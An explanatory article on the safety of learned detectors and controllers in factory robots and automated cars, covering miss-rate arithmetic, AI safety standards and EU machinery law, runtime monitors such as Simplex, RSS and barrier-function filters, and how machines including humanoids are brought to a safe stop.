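A learned detector that finds the person in 99.9% of pictures can still be unsafe, because workers are in danger when it keeps missing them until it is too late for the robot to stop. A benchmark usually averages over pictures, so missing someone 20 metres away lowers the score as much as missing someone within the robot's reach.

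Suppose the detector checks ten frames per second and misses one in 1,000. With someone in view all the time, it would miss 36 frames an hour. Most of these misses would do no harm, because the next frame would come a tenth of a second later. The rate of dangerous misses is approximately:

dangerous misses per hour = E × (b + (1 − b) × qᵏ)

People enter the robot's space E times per hour, and each time the detector has k frames in which it could still spot them in time. In a share b of the entries, the detector misses the person in every frame. In the other entries, it misses the person in each frame independently with probability q.

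The table below uses invented figures and assumes ten entries an hour. Both detectors miss 0.1% of frames overall, so they would get the same benchmark score. With the first, no single cause makes it miss every frame of an entry (b = 0, q = 0.001). The second misses every frame of one entry in 10,000, perhaps because the worker is wearing a hooded coat (b = 0.0001, q = 0.0009).

| Frames in which to spot the person | First detector, dangerous misses per hour | Second detector, dangerous misses per hour |
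|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² | 10⁻² |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻³ |
| 5 | 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻³ |

The PL d limit of 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour applies to hardware faults, but it is a useful comparison here. With three frames, the first detector's failure rate is a hundredth of the limit, while the second's is a thousand times the limit. Extra frames barely help the second detector, because whatever makes it miss the coat in one frame is still there in the next. Allowing for two more frames also adds 0.2 seconds to the reaction time and 52 centimetres to the required gap.

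By the 3/N rule, a detector that sees ten entries an hour would have to detect about 30 million independent entries without a miss to show that it meets this limit. One cell would need about 340 years of continuous operation to collect that many. A thousand cells could do it in about four months, but only if a separate system recorded every entry and the developer left the software unchanged.

Adding a different kind of sensor is more practical. A laser scanner at shin height doesn't depend on recognising a coat, so it can trigger the protective stop, and the network can slow the robot before that point. As with the parked van, though, an obstacle can hide the person from both sensors.

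### Guidance and certificates for AI sensors

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, covers the use of AI in safety functions. IBF Solutions describes it as the first document to provide a basis for such use. The report divides AI technology into three classes. Developers can assess Class I technology with existing safety standards. Class II technology does not fully meet those standards, but developers can fill the gaps with additional methods, such as extra testing and supervision. For Class III technology, no known set of methods is sufficient.

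The report also distinguishes between AI that makes decisions within a safety function, AI that only helps engineers develop one, and AI elsewhere in the machine. A network that decides whether to stop the arm needs the most evidence. The same network used only to choose the next casting might need much less, provided its mistakes cannot disable or overload the safeguard. The report offers guidance, not requirements, so a manufacturer cannot claim to comply with it as with a standard. ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to provide requirements.

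Certified AI sensors are still rare. The clearest example is a camera from the Czech company Invanta that stops a machine when it detects a person in a critical zone. Invanta says in *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) that the camera meets SIL 1 and is the first of its kind to be certified. However, SIL 1 is one level below what a robot's protective stop normally needs.

Other products combine a certified sensor with AI software, and buyers should check which part the certificate covers. According to the training company AI CERTs, the robot maker KUKA and its partner Algorized use a SIL 2 radar module with an AI model that distinguishes people from robots and predicts where they will go. The radar's certificate does not show that the model classifies people correctly. Similarly, SICK's and Sonair's certificates cover measuring distance in three dimensions, not recognising people with a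 neural network.

Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, writes that technical and legislative challenges still prevent the use of AI in safety-critical environments. Its white paper bases the development of a person detector for factories on the road-vehicle specification ISO/PAS 8800. In Germany, DGUV (2026) has issued a test principle for machine-mounted cameras that distinguish people from objects by shape. The principle has been in force since 1 February 2026 and refers to a standard for the pedestrian dummies used in vehicle tests. Such dummies make results comparable between laboratories, but a manufacturer still needs evidence that its system detects workers who are kneeling, partly hidden or unusually dressed.

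### What EU law requires of learning safeguards

From 20 January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will require third-party assessment of safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and of safety systems with such behaviour built into a machine. A notified body, an organisation authorised to assess products under EU law, must carry out the assessment even if the manufacturer has followed every relevant standard.

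Control systems with self-evolving behaviour that operate with varying levels of autonomy must also meet these requirements:

- The machine must not act outside its defined task and movement space.
- It must be possible to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.
- Software-based safety systems must be able to record data on their safety-related decisions, and those data must be kept for a year.

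For all machines, the manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, including while the machine is learning. For example, a robot could not reduce the distance it must keep from people after a month without an accident.

The regulation does not define "self-evolving", and most networks stop learning before the manufacturer sells them. Intertek (2025), which sells assessment services, argues that these frozen networks count as self-evolving because learning shaped their behaviour. The law firm Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026) similarly states that any machine learning in a safety function needs a notified body. But IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes* gives the example of an algorithm that continuously updates. The regulation's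 wording is closer to this narrower reading, because it refers to hazards from an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour during its lifecycle, and a frozen network does not evolve.

The dispute currently makes little practical difference for a person detector sold separately. Devices that detect people fall into another category in the regulation, and their manufacturers may assess their own products only if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. No such standard covers AI yet, so a notified body has to be involved whichever definition applies. The definition matters more for a company that builds a frozen network into its own machine, because the detection devices in that category are components sold separately.

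The draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) show that guidance on AI was still pending in April. The planned guide to the regulation may clarify the term, but it will not be binding. Sensor certificates issued under the old Machinery Directive remain valid until their expiry dates. If new AI requirements apply to a sensor, its manufacturer can obtain a supplementary certificate covering only those requirements.

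The 2026 amendments did not change the rule on third-party assessment. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* lists changes to Articles 8, 20 and 47, but none to the annex that contains the self-evolving categories. The Commission must add further AI requirements that apply by 2 August 2028. Manufacturers may use recognised standards under the AI Act to show that high-risk AI meets the Machinery Regulation's requirements until standards for AI under that regulation are available.

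Social Europe objects that the change temporarily leaves manufacturers without equivalent AI-specific rules, for example on data governance. It is right about data governance, because the regulation's current requirements cover movement limits and records but not how a developer chooses and labels training pictures. A notified body can still ask about those pictures but has less specific legal text to rely on.

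### What false stops cost

Even a well-designed safety system reduces output. The moving spheres in *Learning-augmented robotic automation* increased production time by 11% compared with running without safety interventions, which would add about 53 minutes to the work of an eight-hour shift. The paper reports that this was still more efficient than a conventional method that adjusts the robot's speed according to its distance from people.

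False alarms also reduce the robot's working time. At ten frames per second, a detector that mistakes a shadow for a person once in 100,000 frames stops the robot about three times in an eight-hour shift, and one that does so once in 10,000 frames stops it about 29 times. If someone needs two minutes to check the cell and press reset each time, 29 stops take nearly an hour. Developers can reduce false alarms by having the robot stop only when the detector reports a person in two successive frames, but this adds at least a tenth of a second to the reaction time and makes the system more likely to miss a person.

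Frequent false stops also give workers a reason to bypass the safeguard, for example by covering a sensor or setting a smaller distance. In 2006, the German accident insurers estimated that more than a third of the protective devices on metalworking machines were bypassed at least some of the time. If workers bypass the detector for 1% of the shift and people enter the cell ten times an hour, someone enters unprotected every ten hours on average. That is 100,000 times the rate PL d allows for dangerous failures. A more sensitive detector can make the cell more dangerous if its false alarms lead workers to bypass it.

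The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as someone bypassing a sensor that stops the robot 29 times a shift. Manufacturers can reduce the temptation by slowing the robot before stopping it, marking the edge of the zone on the floor and allowing automatic restart where the sensors can confirm that the zone is empty. Factories should record what triggered each stop and ask the workers about it. If most stops occur when a forklift passes, moving its route by a metre may prevent them without reducing anyone's protection.

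## Monitoring a learned controller while it runs

A runtime monitor is a separate component that watches a running system and intervenes when the system crosses a limit. Engineers use one when safeguards have to distinguish dangerous movements from safe ones, as in a robotaxi, which cannot simply stop whenever there is doubt. For a robot arm, a scanner can halt the arm whenever someone comes close, whatever its controller was about to do.

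### A complex controller and a simple checker

In the Simplex architecture, also called doer and checker, a complex controller proposes actions, a simpler checker tests them, and a verified fallback takes over when a proposal fails. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it was originally designed to let engineers try out new controllers on safety-critical systems. It suits neural networks because engineers have to verify only the checker and the fallback. Complete verification of realistic learned systems is not yet feasible, according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026).

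In a car, each control cycle might run as follows.

1. The network proposes a path for the next few seconds.
2. The checker predicts where the car will be at the next cycle if it follows that path.
3. If the fallback could still keep the car safe from there, the car follows the proposal.
4. If not, the fallback takes over immediately.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) calls the states from which the fallback can keep the machine safe "recoverable". A car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 6 metres per second squared needs 33 metres to stop. If a wall is 36 metres ahead and the checker runs ten times a second, the car will be 34 metres from the wall at the next check and can still stop. At the following check it would be 32 metres away, too close to stop, so the fallback has to start braking at 34 metres. This method keeps the car safe only if the checker and the fallback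 run correctly every time, which is a good reason to give them their own computer and power supply.

The fallback can be simple. In Auto GCAS, which keeps fighter aircraft from hitting the ground, it is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up (*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021). If a fallback is too complicated to verify in advance, engineers can test its plans during operation too. The machine keeps the last plan that passed and returns to it if no newer plan passes. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues proved in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) that such checks can replace advance verification. In one of their case studies, a group of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks did not collide, although the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

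All of this depends on the checker detecting the danger. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, use a checker that finds obstacles from the geometry of lidar measurements, without a neural network. It is certain to detect an obstacle only if the obstacle is tall enough for its distance:

y ≥ kx + b

Here y is the obstacle's height, x is its distance, and k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. If k is 0.01 and b is 0.1 metres, the checker is certain to detect a person lying in the road, 30 centimetres high, only within 20 metres. By the braking formula from the parked-van example, the car can stop in that distance only if it is travelling at 51 kilometres per hour or less.

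The checker must also act in time. Bansal and colleagues' simulated lidar took two measurements a second, so a measurement could be up to half a second late. In this example, that delay would lower the maximum safe speed to about 42 kilometres per hour. Their guarantee assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are standing still or moving away, so it does not cover a child running across the road.

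A checker that shares the controller's blind spots adds little protection. Suppose a learned filter removes raindrops from the lidar data before the network and the checker receive it. If the filter also removes a child, neither will detect the child. Bansal and colleagues prove that the guarantee fails if the checker uses data from an earlier stage of the processing it is meant to check.

Bansal and colleagues let the checker use the network's lane markings, because lane detection and obstacle detection exchange no data. The car then brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, releases the accelerator for one in the next lane, and ignores those further away. This avoids unnecessary stops, which were a major drawback of the earlier design. But the two functions can still fail together, for example in low sun. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that their version is slightly riskier than the earlier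 one when both fail.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The rules that a checker applies can be quite simple. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017, defines safe distances for common traffic situations. For a car following another, the minimum gap is:

d = v_r t + ½at² + (v_r + at)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

The rear car travels at speed v_r and the front car at v_f. The formula assumes that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at B, while the rear car keeps accelerating at a for its response time t and then brakes at b or more.

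Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, the response time is 0.5 seconds, the acceleration is 2 metres per second squared, the minimum braking is 4 and the maximum braking is 8. The rear car covers 10.25 metres before it brakes and 55.1 metres while braking, and the front car stops within 25 metres:

d = 10.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40 metres

That is a gap of two seconds. If the car is closer, the checker tells it to brake.

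The result depends heavily on the assumed braking. If the rear car can brake as hard as the front one, at 8 metres per second squared, the required gap shrinks to 13 metres. If rain limits the rear car to 3 metres per second squared while the front car can still brake at 8, the gap grows to 59 metres. Developers have an incentive to assume hard braking, because it lets the car follow closely and annoys passengers less, so a reviewer should ask for braking measurements on wet roads and with worn tyres.

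A checker must also be able to override the network, because a correct rule is useless if the car does not follow it. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a simulated drive in which animals crossed the road and RSS requested braking. The software weighed that request against the network's plan, gave the plan a higher score and followed it. The car braked later but still hit the animals.

### Filtering a robot's commands

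Simplex switches from one controller to another, which can be abrupt. A safety filter instead changes the command by as little as possible. One way to build such a filter is with a control barrier function, h, which is positive when the machine is safe and zero at the limit. The filter allows a command only if:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The constant α sets how quickly the machine may approach the limit. The machine can move almost freely when it is far from the limit and h is large, but h is zero at the limit and must not fall any further.

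Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from a person who is standing still. Engineers set h to the distance minus 0.5 metres, and α to 2 per second. The robot's speed towards the person can then be at most twice h.

| Distance to the person | Highest speed towards them |
|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 2.0 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 1.0 m/s |
| 0.7 m | 0.4 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 |

When the robot is 1 metre from the person, the network might command a velocity of 1.5 metres per second towards the person and 0.5 metres per second sideways. The filter reduces the approach speed to 1.0 metres per second and leaves the sideways speed unchanged, so the robot approaches more slowly but keeps moving around the person.

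If the person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, the filter has to subtract that speed from the limit. At a distance of 1 metre, the limit becomes −0.6 metres per second, so the robot must back away. If there is a wall behind it, no command satisfies the condition, so the robot still needs a fallback.

The filter also assumes that the robot can slow down as fast as the table requires. At 2 metres per second and 1.5 metres from the person, the robot must brake at 4 metres per second squared. If it can brake at only 1.5 metres per second squared, it needs 1.33 metres to stop and ends up 33 centimetres closer to the person than the limit allows. Engineers can prevent this by choosing a smaller α or by including the stopping distance in h.

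### Signs that the network is unreliable

Both kinds of rule need correct distances, which often come from a learned detector. If the detector misses a cyclist, RSS calculates no gap to them, and h has no term for them. So engineers also look for signs that the detector's output is unreliable.

An obvious warning sign is an input unlike anything in the training data. In random network distillation, engineers train one network to reproduce the outputs of another, which has random, fixed weights, on familiar pictures. The two networks' outputs tend to differ more on unfamiliar pictures, so the size of the difference serves as a novelty score. But an unfamiliar input is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a robot may handle a mug of a new colour well.

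Disagreement between models can also indicate that a learned controller is failing. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) includes a method that compares the positions three separately trained networks choose for a surgical robot. If two of them send an instrument to 31 and 32 millimetres and the third sends it to 47, at least one is probably wrong. But if all three learned from the same demonstrations, they may make the same mistake, which the comparison would miss.

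Engineers can also program the system to compare readings from different sensors. If the lidar measures a solid object 20 metres ahead and the camera network detects an empty road, the car should slow down before its software determines which is right. The system can check that results are consistent over time as well. The Uber test car in Tempe kept reclassifying the woman it later hit, and a check for repeated reclassification could have warned the operator seconds before the impact.

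All these methods produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the monitor raises an alarm. Conformal prediction sets that threshold from successful runs. The surgical study recorded the highest score in each of 19 successful runs and used the largest of the 19 as the threshold. The highest score in a new successful run is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20, so it has a 5% chance of exceeding the other 19 and causing a false alarm.

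This reasoning requires the runs to be exchangeable, meaning that the 19 runs and the new one were equally likely to occur in any order. If the hospital changes its lamps, new runs are no longer exchangeable with the old ones, and the 5% no longer applies. *SAFECAST* (2026) studies whether training and calibrating a monitor on deliberately altered scenes helps it handle such changes.

Even without a change, the 5% false-alarm rate is an average over many possible sets of 19 runs. About one set in seven gives a threshold that raises false alarms in more than 10% of successful runs. The calculation also doesn't measure how many failures the monitor will catch, so a monitor that never raises an alarm would pass.

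### Monitors tested on driving

In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) trained a monitor to predict collisions up to three seconds ahead. It reads the messages between the parts of Apollo, Baidu's driving software, including detected obstacles, predicted movements, the planned path and the control commands. They tested it in simulated drives averaging roughly 15 seconds. The counts below are calculated from their published percentages, with the monitor's threshold set to flag 5% of safe frames.

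| | Cars cutting in on a highway | Junction without protected turns |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous frames flagged | 49% | 65% |
| Collision drives with an alarm | 25 of 25 | 98 of 99 |
| Collision-free drives with an alarm | 42 of 50 | 26 of 33 |
| Median warning time | 4.2 s | 2.8 s |

The warning times are useful. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour needs about 1.4 seconds of warning to stop short of a stationary obstacle by braking hard, or 2.8 seconds to do so by braking gently. A simpler monitor based on time to collision gave a median warning of only 1.1 seconds at the junction. With that much warning, the car would hit the obstacle at more than 20 kilometres per hour.

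False alarms are a serious problem. When the monitor flagged 5% of safe frames, it raised an alarm in most of the safe drives, because each second of driving contained 20 frames. With a threshold chosen to flag 1%, it raised alarms in only 4 of the 33 safe drives at the junction, but it also missed 35 of the 99 collisions.

RSS did worse in the same tests, raising an alarm in 3 of the 25 highway collisions and never in the last three seconds before impact. This is weak evidence against RSS as a safeguard, because it is designed to keep a car out of danger rather than to predict crashes, and the result depends on how the researchers implemented it. The result does show that a rule for safe gaps can miss some failures of complex driving software.

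In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) examined VAD, a network that plans a car's path directly from camera images. They counted a plan as a failure if it was more than 2 metres from the human driver's path on average, or would have hit something the human driver avoided. They compared monitors by how often each gave a randomly chosen failure a higher score than a randomly chosen success, which guessing would do 50% of the time.

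Novelty scores reached only 50% to 53%, so an image's unfamiliarity was almost useless as a warning. Monitors trained on examples of failure reached 75% to 90%, depending on their inputs. But much of a monitor's success can come from recognising difficult situations rather than bad plans. For plans that headed in the wrong direction, a monitor given only whether the car was due to turn or go straight reached 80%, because such failures mostly happen in turns. On sharp bends, where these failures were most common, every monitor was close to guessing.

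### Monitors tested on robots

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) combines a novelty score with a measure of how scattered the robot's possible next movements are. The robot's software can generate many candidate movements for the same picture. The measure is low when these cluster into a few clear choices, even different ones such as gripping a cup from the left or the right, and high when they spread in all directions. The researchers tested the method on five tasks, two of them with real robots.

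| Alarm rule | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged | Average alarm time, as a share of the time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores high, sensitive threshold | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Both scores high, conformal threshold | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Either score high, conformal threshold | 98% | 82% | 8% |

The last row has the earliest alarms because the monitor raises one in nearly every run. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) also notes that early detection alone does not make a detector useful.

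The second row shows how a conformal guarantee can fail. The researchers set the threshold for a false-alarm rate of between 1% and 10%, but the monitor flagged 16% of successful runs. They had calibrated it on runs under familiar conditions but tested it partly with changed objects and positions, so the calibration and test runs were not exchangeable. They had also used the same runs for training and calibration, which, strictly speaking, the guarantee does not allow.

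A monitor can detect a failure without identifying what went wrong, but a robot that has dropped a part needs a different response from one that is stuck. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tested how well a monitor could identify the type of failure on a real robot whose software turns camera images and spoken or written instructions into movements. One version of the monitor was correct 54% of the time in situations like those in its training data. In new situations it was correct 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

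Most of these studies define failure as not completing the task. In *FailureSpot* (2026), for example, researchers watched recordings and marked when the robot first missed an object, got stuck or stood idle. An idle robot is usually harmless, but a robot that completes its task may have brushed a worker's face. The detection rates are therefore evidence about productivity more than about injury. A factory still needs the separate safeguards that measure distance and limit force.

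### How many false alarms are acceptable

The share of alarms that are genuine depends on how often the robot fails. Suppose a robot fails in 5% of its runs and uses the most accurate monitor in Römer and colleagues' table. In 1,000 runs, the monitor catches about 46 of the 50 failures and stops about 333 of the 950 successful runs, so only one alarm in eight is genuine. If the robot failed in half its runs, nearly three in four alarms would be genuine.

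Dangerous errors by a robotaxi are far rarer. Suppose its software mishandles a hazard badly enough to cause a crash once in 5,000 hours, which is once in 6 million periods of three seconds. The number of crashes that the monitor avoids per hazard, minus those it causes, is:

net benefit = R − N × F × c

R is the share of hazards the monitor catches in time, N is the number of safe periods per hazard, F is the share of safe periods with a false alarm, and c is the chance that a false alarm causes a crash. In this invented example, N is 6 million, and c is one in 10,000 because the car behind usually brakes in time.

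| Threshold | Hazards caught, R | False-alarm rate, F | False alarms in 100 hours | Net benefit per hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 1 in 100 | 1,200 | −5.0 |
| Medium | 90% | 1 in 10,000 | 12 | 0.84 |
| High | 60% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.12 | 0.60 |

The low threshold catches the most hazards but causes six crashes for each one it prevents. The medium threshold is best, even though only about one alarm in 670 is genuine. Passengers might not accept hard braking every eight hours, so a developer might choose a threshold between medium and high.

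A milder response allows a lower threshold. If the car only eases off the accelerator, one false alarm in a million might cause a crash, so false alarms at the low threshold would cause only 0.06 crashes per hazard. But easing off would prevent fewer crashes than braking. The car can therefore slow down at a low score and brake hard only at a high one.

Developers need false-alarm rates from ordinary driving to make this calculation. In the simulated tests by Cheng and colleagues, a third of the highway drives and three-quarters of the junction drives ended in a collision, so the share of alarms that were genuine was far higher than it would be on a real road.

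### Leaving the operational design domain

A monitor should also check whether the car is still within its operational design domain (ODD), because the evidence in the safety case applies only there. The developer turns each limit of the ODD into something the car can measure.

| Limit | What the car can measure | How the check can fail |
|---|---|---|
| No heavy rain | A rain sensor, and how many lidar pulses bounce off drops | The rain has stopped, but the road is flooded |
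| Position known to within 30 cm | How well the lidar scan fits the map, compared with wheel and satellite data | One stretch of tunnel wall fits the map as well as another |
| Mapped road is open | Cones, barriers and signs that are not on the map, and reports from other cars | The network does not detect the cones |

A limit on a condition such as rainfall needs two thresholds, one for leaving the ODD and a stricter one for re-entering it. If the car left its ODD at 5 millimetres of rain an hour and re-entered it at 4.9, it might switch back and forth every few seconds. The developer could instead require the rain to stay below 3 millimetres an hour for ten minutes before automated driving resumes.

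A car may have little time to react when its lidar scan stops matching the map. Suppose its position estimate is accurate to within 10 centimetres at that moment. The car then has to rely on its wheel sensors, which add a centimetre of error per metre travelled. If the position error must stay within 30 centimetres, the car reaches that limit after 20 metres, or 1.4 seconds at 50 kilometres per hour, so it should begin its fallback manoeuvre as soon as it loses the match.

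An unmapped closure is harder to detect than rain because the car has to recognise it. A network trained on few pictures of ramps closed by a single row of cones may classify such a ramp as open road with a score of 99%. The score measures how strongly the picture resembles what the network learned to label as open road, not how likely the label is to be right. Training rewards high scores for the correct label on familiar pictures and usually does nothing to lower the scores on unfamiliar ones.

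An uncertainty monitor will therefore detect no problem. In another simulated drive in *AutoAgent0*, a pedestrian stood in the car's lane. The uncertainty monitor intervened only after three consecutive warnings, but the warning ended sooner than that, and the car hit the pedestrian. RSS avoided the collision in the same scene because it checked the distance rather than the network's confidence.

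The monitor needs information from outside the network to catch a confident error. For the closed ramp, this could be a list of closures from the road authority, or the fact that every other car is driving past the ramp. A person watching remotely may also notice the error, but perhaps only after the car has entered the construction site.

### End-to-end driving

In conventional driving software, one part detects objects, another predicts their movements and a third plans a path. A checker can compare the list of detected objects with the lidar data, or the planned path with the predicted movements. An end-to-end system does all three tasks in a single network and may produce few intermediate results to check. Cheng and colleagues' monitor, for example, would lose most of its inputs.

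A separate lidar detector can still check whether the planned path leads into an obstacle, and RSS can check the gap to the car in front. Neither needs access to the network. Advani and colleagues found that using the network's internal values did not improve their monitors. A monitor that used only VAD's planned path, the car's motion and its route instruction reached 90%. One that used the internal values reached 84%, and one that used both reached 89%. But they studied only two networks, on recorded drives, and their monitors predicted that a plan was bad without showing why.

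Correcting an end-to-end system is harder than checking it. When a checker rejects a path, it would ideally send the planner the obstacle's location and request another path, which is less disruptive than an emergency stop. Bansal and colleagues could not do this with their end-to-end network, TransFuser++, because it had no input for such a constraint, so they had to test that part of their design on a conventional planner. TransFuser++ did output lane markings and detected objects. Developers can train an end-to-end system to produce such results as well as the path, though the path may not depend on them.

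End-to-end driving has a strong commercial case because conventional systems need high-precision 3D maps and expensive sensors, according to The Japan News' *Govt, Carmakers to Join Hands on Autonomous Cars With AI* (2025). Japanese carmakers held back from the newer approach because of safety concerns, but the government decided to support it financially because it expected such cars to become mainstream.

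In its paper of 3 October 2026 to the UN working group, Japan raises the concerns about opaque decisions described earlier but also lists benefits of end-to-end systems. GlobalAutoRegs summarises these benefits as flexible responses to traffic and lower deployment costs. Before considering specific amendments, the group would discuss whether such systems need their own requirements.

According to a separate Japanese status update summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the developers and governments that gave Japan their views broadly agree that Regulation No. 185 already applies to end-to-end systems and that regulators should not treat them as a special case. They also accept that explaining decisions and finding the root cause of a failure are important. Japan wants to explore explainability further as a basis for root-cause analysis and corrective action.

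The developers have a good argument about driving behaviour, since a pedestrian needs the same protection whatever software is driving, but it is weaker for what happens after a crash. If a conventional car hits a cyclist, engineers can look up whether its software failed to detect the cyclist or predicted the wrong movement, and repair that part. With an end-to-end network, they may have to retrain the whole system and infer from new tests whether the fault has gone. A requirement to record intermediate results, or to show by experiment which parts of a scene changed the car's path, could apply to both designs, but it would create much more new work for developers of end-to-end systems.

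## Bringing one machine to a safe stop

A monitor's alarm protects people only if the machine can then stop without hurting anyone, so engineers design the stop as carefully as the system that triggers it.

### The three stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three ways to stop.

| Stop category | What the controls do | Effect on a robot arm | Drawback |
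|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut the power at once | Mechanical brakes clamp the joints | The arm may leave its planned path |
| 1 | Brake with the motors, then cut the power | The arm slows down under control, then the brakes hold it | The motors must work until the arm is still |
| 2 | Brake with the motors and leave the power on | The motors hold the arm in place | A fault could set the arm moving again |

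An emergency stop may use category 0 or 1. The article *Stop Categories* notes that IEC 60204-1, the emergency-stop standard ISO 13850 and the American NFPA 79 all rule out category 2, though a Canadian standard permits it. The power should be off because someone who has just pressed the button may be about to reach into the machine. Control Design's *how machines stop in emergency situations* assigns emergency stops to category 1, but category 0 is better if the motor drive may be faulty.

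In a category 1 stop, an arm can keep moving under power if the drive fails to brake, a weakness that designers can overlook. According to SEW-EURODRIVE's *Notes on the stop categories according to EN 60204-1*, a drive function called SS1-t provides this kind of stop. It starts braking and cuts the power after a fixed time, whether or not the arm has slowed. If that time is half a second and the drive fails to brake, an arm moving at 1 metre per second travels another 50 centimetres before the power goes off. The designer must either add that distance to the safety gap or use a version that monitors the slowdown and cuts the power early if the arm isn't slowing as it should.

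Unlike a protective stop, an emergency stop depends on someone noticing the danger, so Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems* does not count it as a primary means of reducing risk. A factory therefore cannot use an emergency stop button in place of a light curtain.

### From the button to the brake

In the casting cell, an emergency stop might work like this.

1. The button opens two contacts, each in its own circuit. Current normally flows through both, so a cut wire has the same effect as pressing the button.
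2. The safety controller compares the circuits. If only one opens, it stops the arm and blocks a restart until someone repairs the fault.
3. The controller opens two contactors, which are heavy switches placed one after the other in the motor supply. Either can cut the power alone.
4. Springs press the brakes onto the joints. The brakes need power to stay open, so they also close in a power cut.
5. To restart, someone releases the button, checks that the cell is empty, presses reset and then gives a separate start command.

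In ManualsLib's *Protective stop and emergency stop*, a page from a robot manual, the inputs for both kinds of stop have a "category 3" structure under ISO 13849-1, which means that a single fault must not disable the function. These categories are unrelated to the stop categories.

Two contactors are much safer than one only if the controller checks them. Suppose each welds shut once in a million hours on average. If nobody checks them, the chance that both have welded after 20 years is about one in 40. If the controller checks them daily and blocks a restart after the first weld, both would have to weld on the same day, which has a chance of about four in a million over 20 years.

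That calculation assumes that the contactors fail independently. If 2% of welds affect both contactors, because the same short circuit runs through them, the chance that both weld at once within 20 years is about one in 300. Daily checks would only help someone notice sooner. The cell therefore also needs fuses that blow before a short circuit can weld the contacts.

### When cutting the power does harm

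A gripper that holds a casting with an electromagnet drops it when the power fails, but one that closes with a spring and needs power to open keeps holding it.

Cutting the power can also keep a person trapped. By the stiffness figures given earlier, an arm that stops 4 millimetres after touching a hand on a table presses on the hand with 300 newtons, more than twice the limit for sustained force. The brakes then hold the arm in that position. The designer can have the arm back away slightly before the power goes off, or provide a way to release the brakes by hand. Releasing the shoulder brake may let the arm sink further onto the person, so the instructions must specify which brake to release and how to support the arm.

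A robot that balances on two legs needs power just to stay upright. Suppose it weighs 80 kilograms and its centre of mass drops 0.9 metres when it falls:

E = mgh = 80 × 9.81 × 0.9 ≈ 700 joules

For comparison, the limits for a brief blow to the chest correspond to about 1.6 joules of compression. The floor and the robot's own frame would absorb most of the fall's energy, but 1% of that energy would still be more than four times the 1.6 joules.

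Walking slowly hardly changes this. China's first six national standards for humanoids, which take effect on 1 April 2027, recommend a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people, according to Beijing Daily (2026). At that speed, the 80-kilogram robot has only 10 joules of kinetic energy, so nearly all the energy in a fall comes from its height.

### Crouching, collapsing and wheels

One solution is for the robot to crouch before the controls cut the power. If this lowers its centre of mass to 0.4 metres, the remaining energy is about 310 joules, and the robot cannot topple as far. A crouch resembles a category 1 stop and has the same weakness, since it requires working legs and perhaps a second of power. It is therefore more suitable when someone presses the stop button than when the battery dies.

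The German company Neura Robotics has designed its humanoid, the 4NE1, which weighs about 80 kilograms, to handle a leg failure. The company's founder told Mint that if a knee joint stops responding, the robot tries to recover its balance, and if it can't, it collapses onto itself. This releases as much energy as any other fall, but keeps it near the robot's feet. A rigid robot 1.8 metres tall could hit someone anywhere within an area of about 10 square metres as it fell, while a collapse that stays within half a metre of its feet covers less than one square metre. Mint quotes no test results, and the company would need to show that the collapse also works when the robot is carrying a box or leaning over a conveyor.

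Dexmate, in California, avoids legs altogether. Its robots have long arms on a wheeled base that holds the battery and electronics, which keeps the centre of mass low. Its co-founder says that the robot "will not fall", which is too strong, because hard braking can tip a wheeled machine over. It stays upright as long as:

a < g × b/h

Here a is the deceleration, b the horizontal distance from the centre of mass to the front wheels, and h the height of the centre of mass. If b is 0.3 metres and h is 0.4, the robot can brake at up to 7.4 metres per second squared. If lifting a heavy box raises h to 0.9, the limit falls to 3.3. An emergency stop that was safe in tests with empty arms could then tip the robot forward.

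No published safety standard covers these falls yet. The one being prepared, ISO 25785-1, will apply to any industrial mobile robot that has to keep balancing and may fall when it loses power, including four-legged robots. According to ZDNet Korea, the experts chose this definition partly because the industry could not agree on what a humanoid is. The definition is sensible because the hazard comes from the need to balance, not from a humanlike shape. ISO approved the project in May 2025, and more than 120 experts from 17 countries aim to publish the standard around May 2028.

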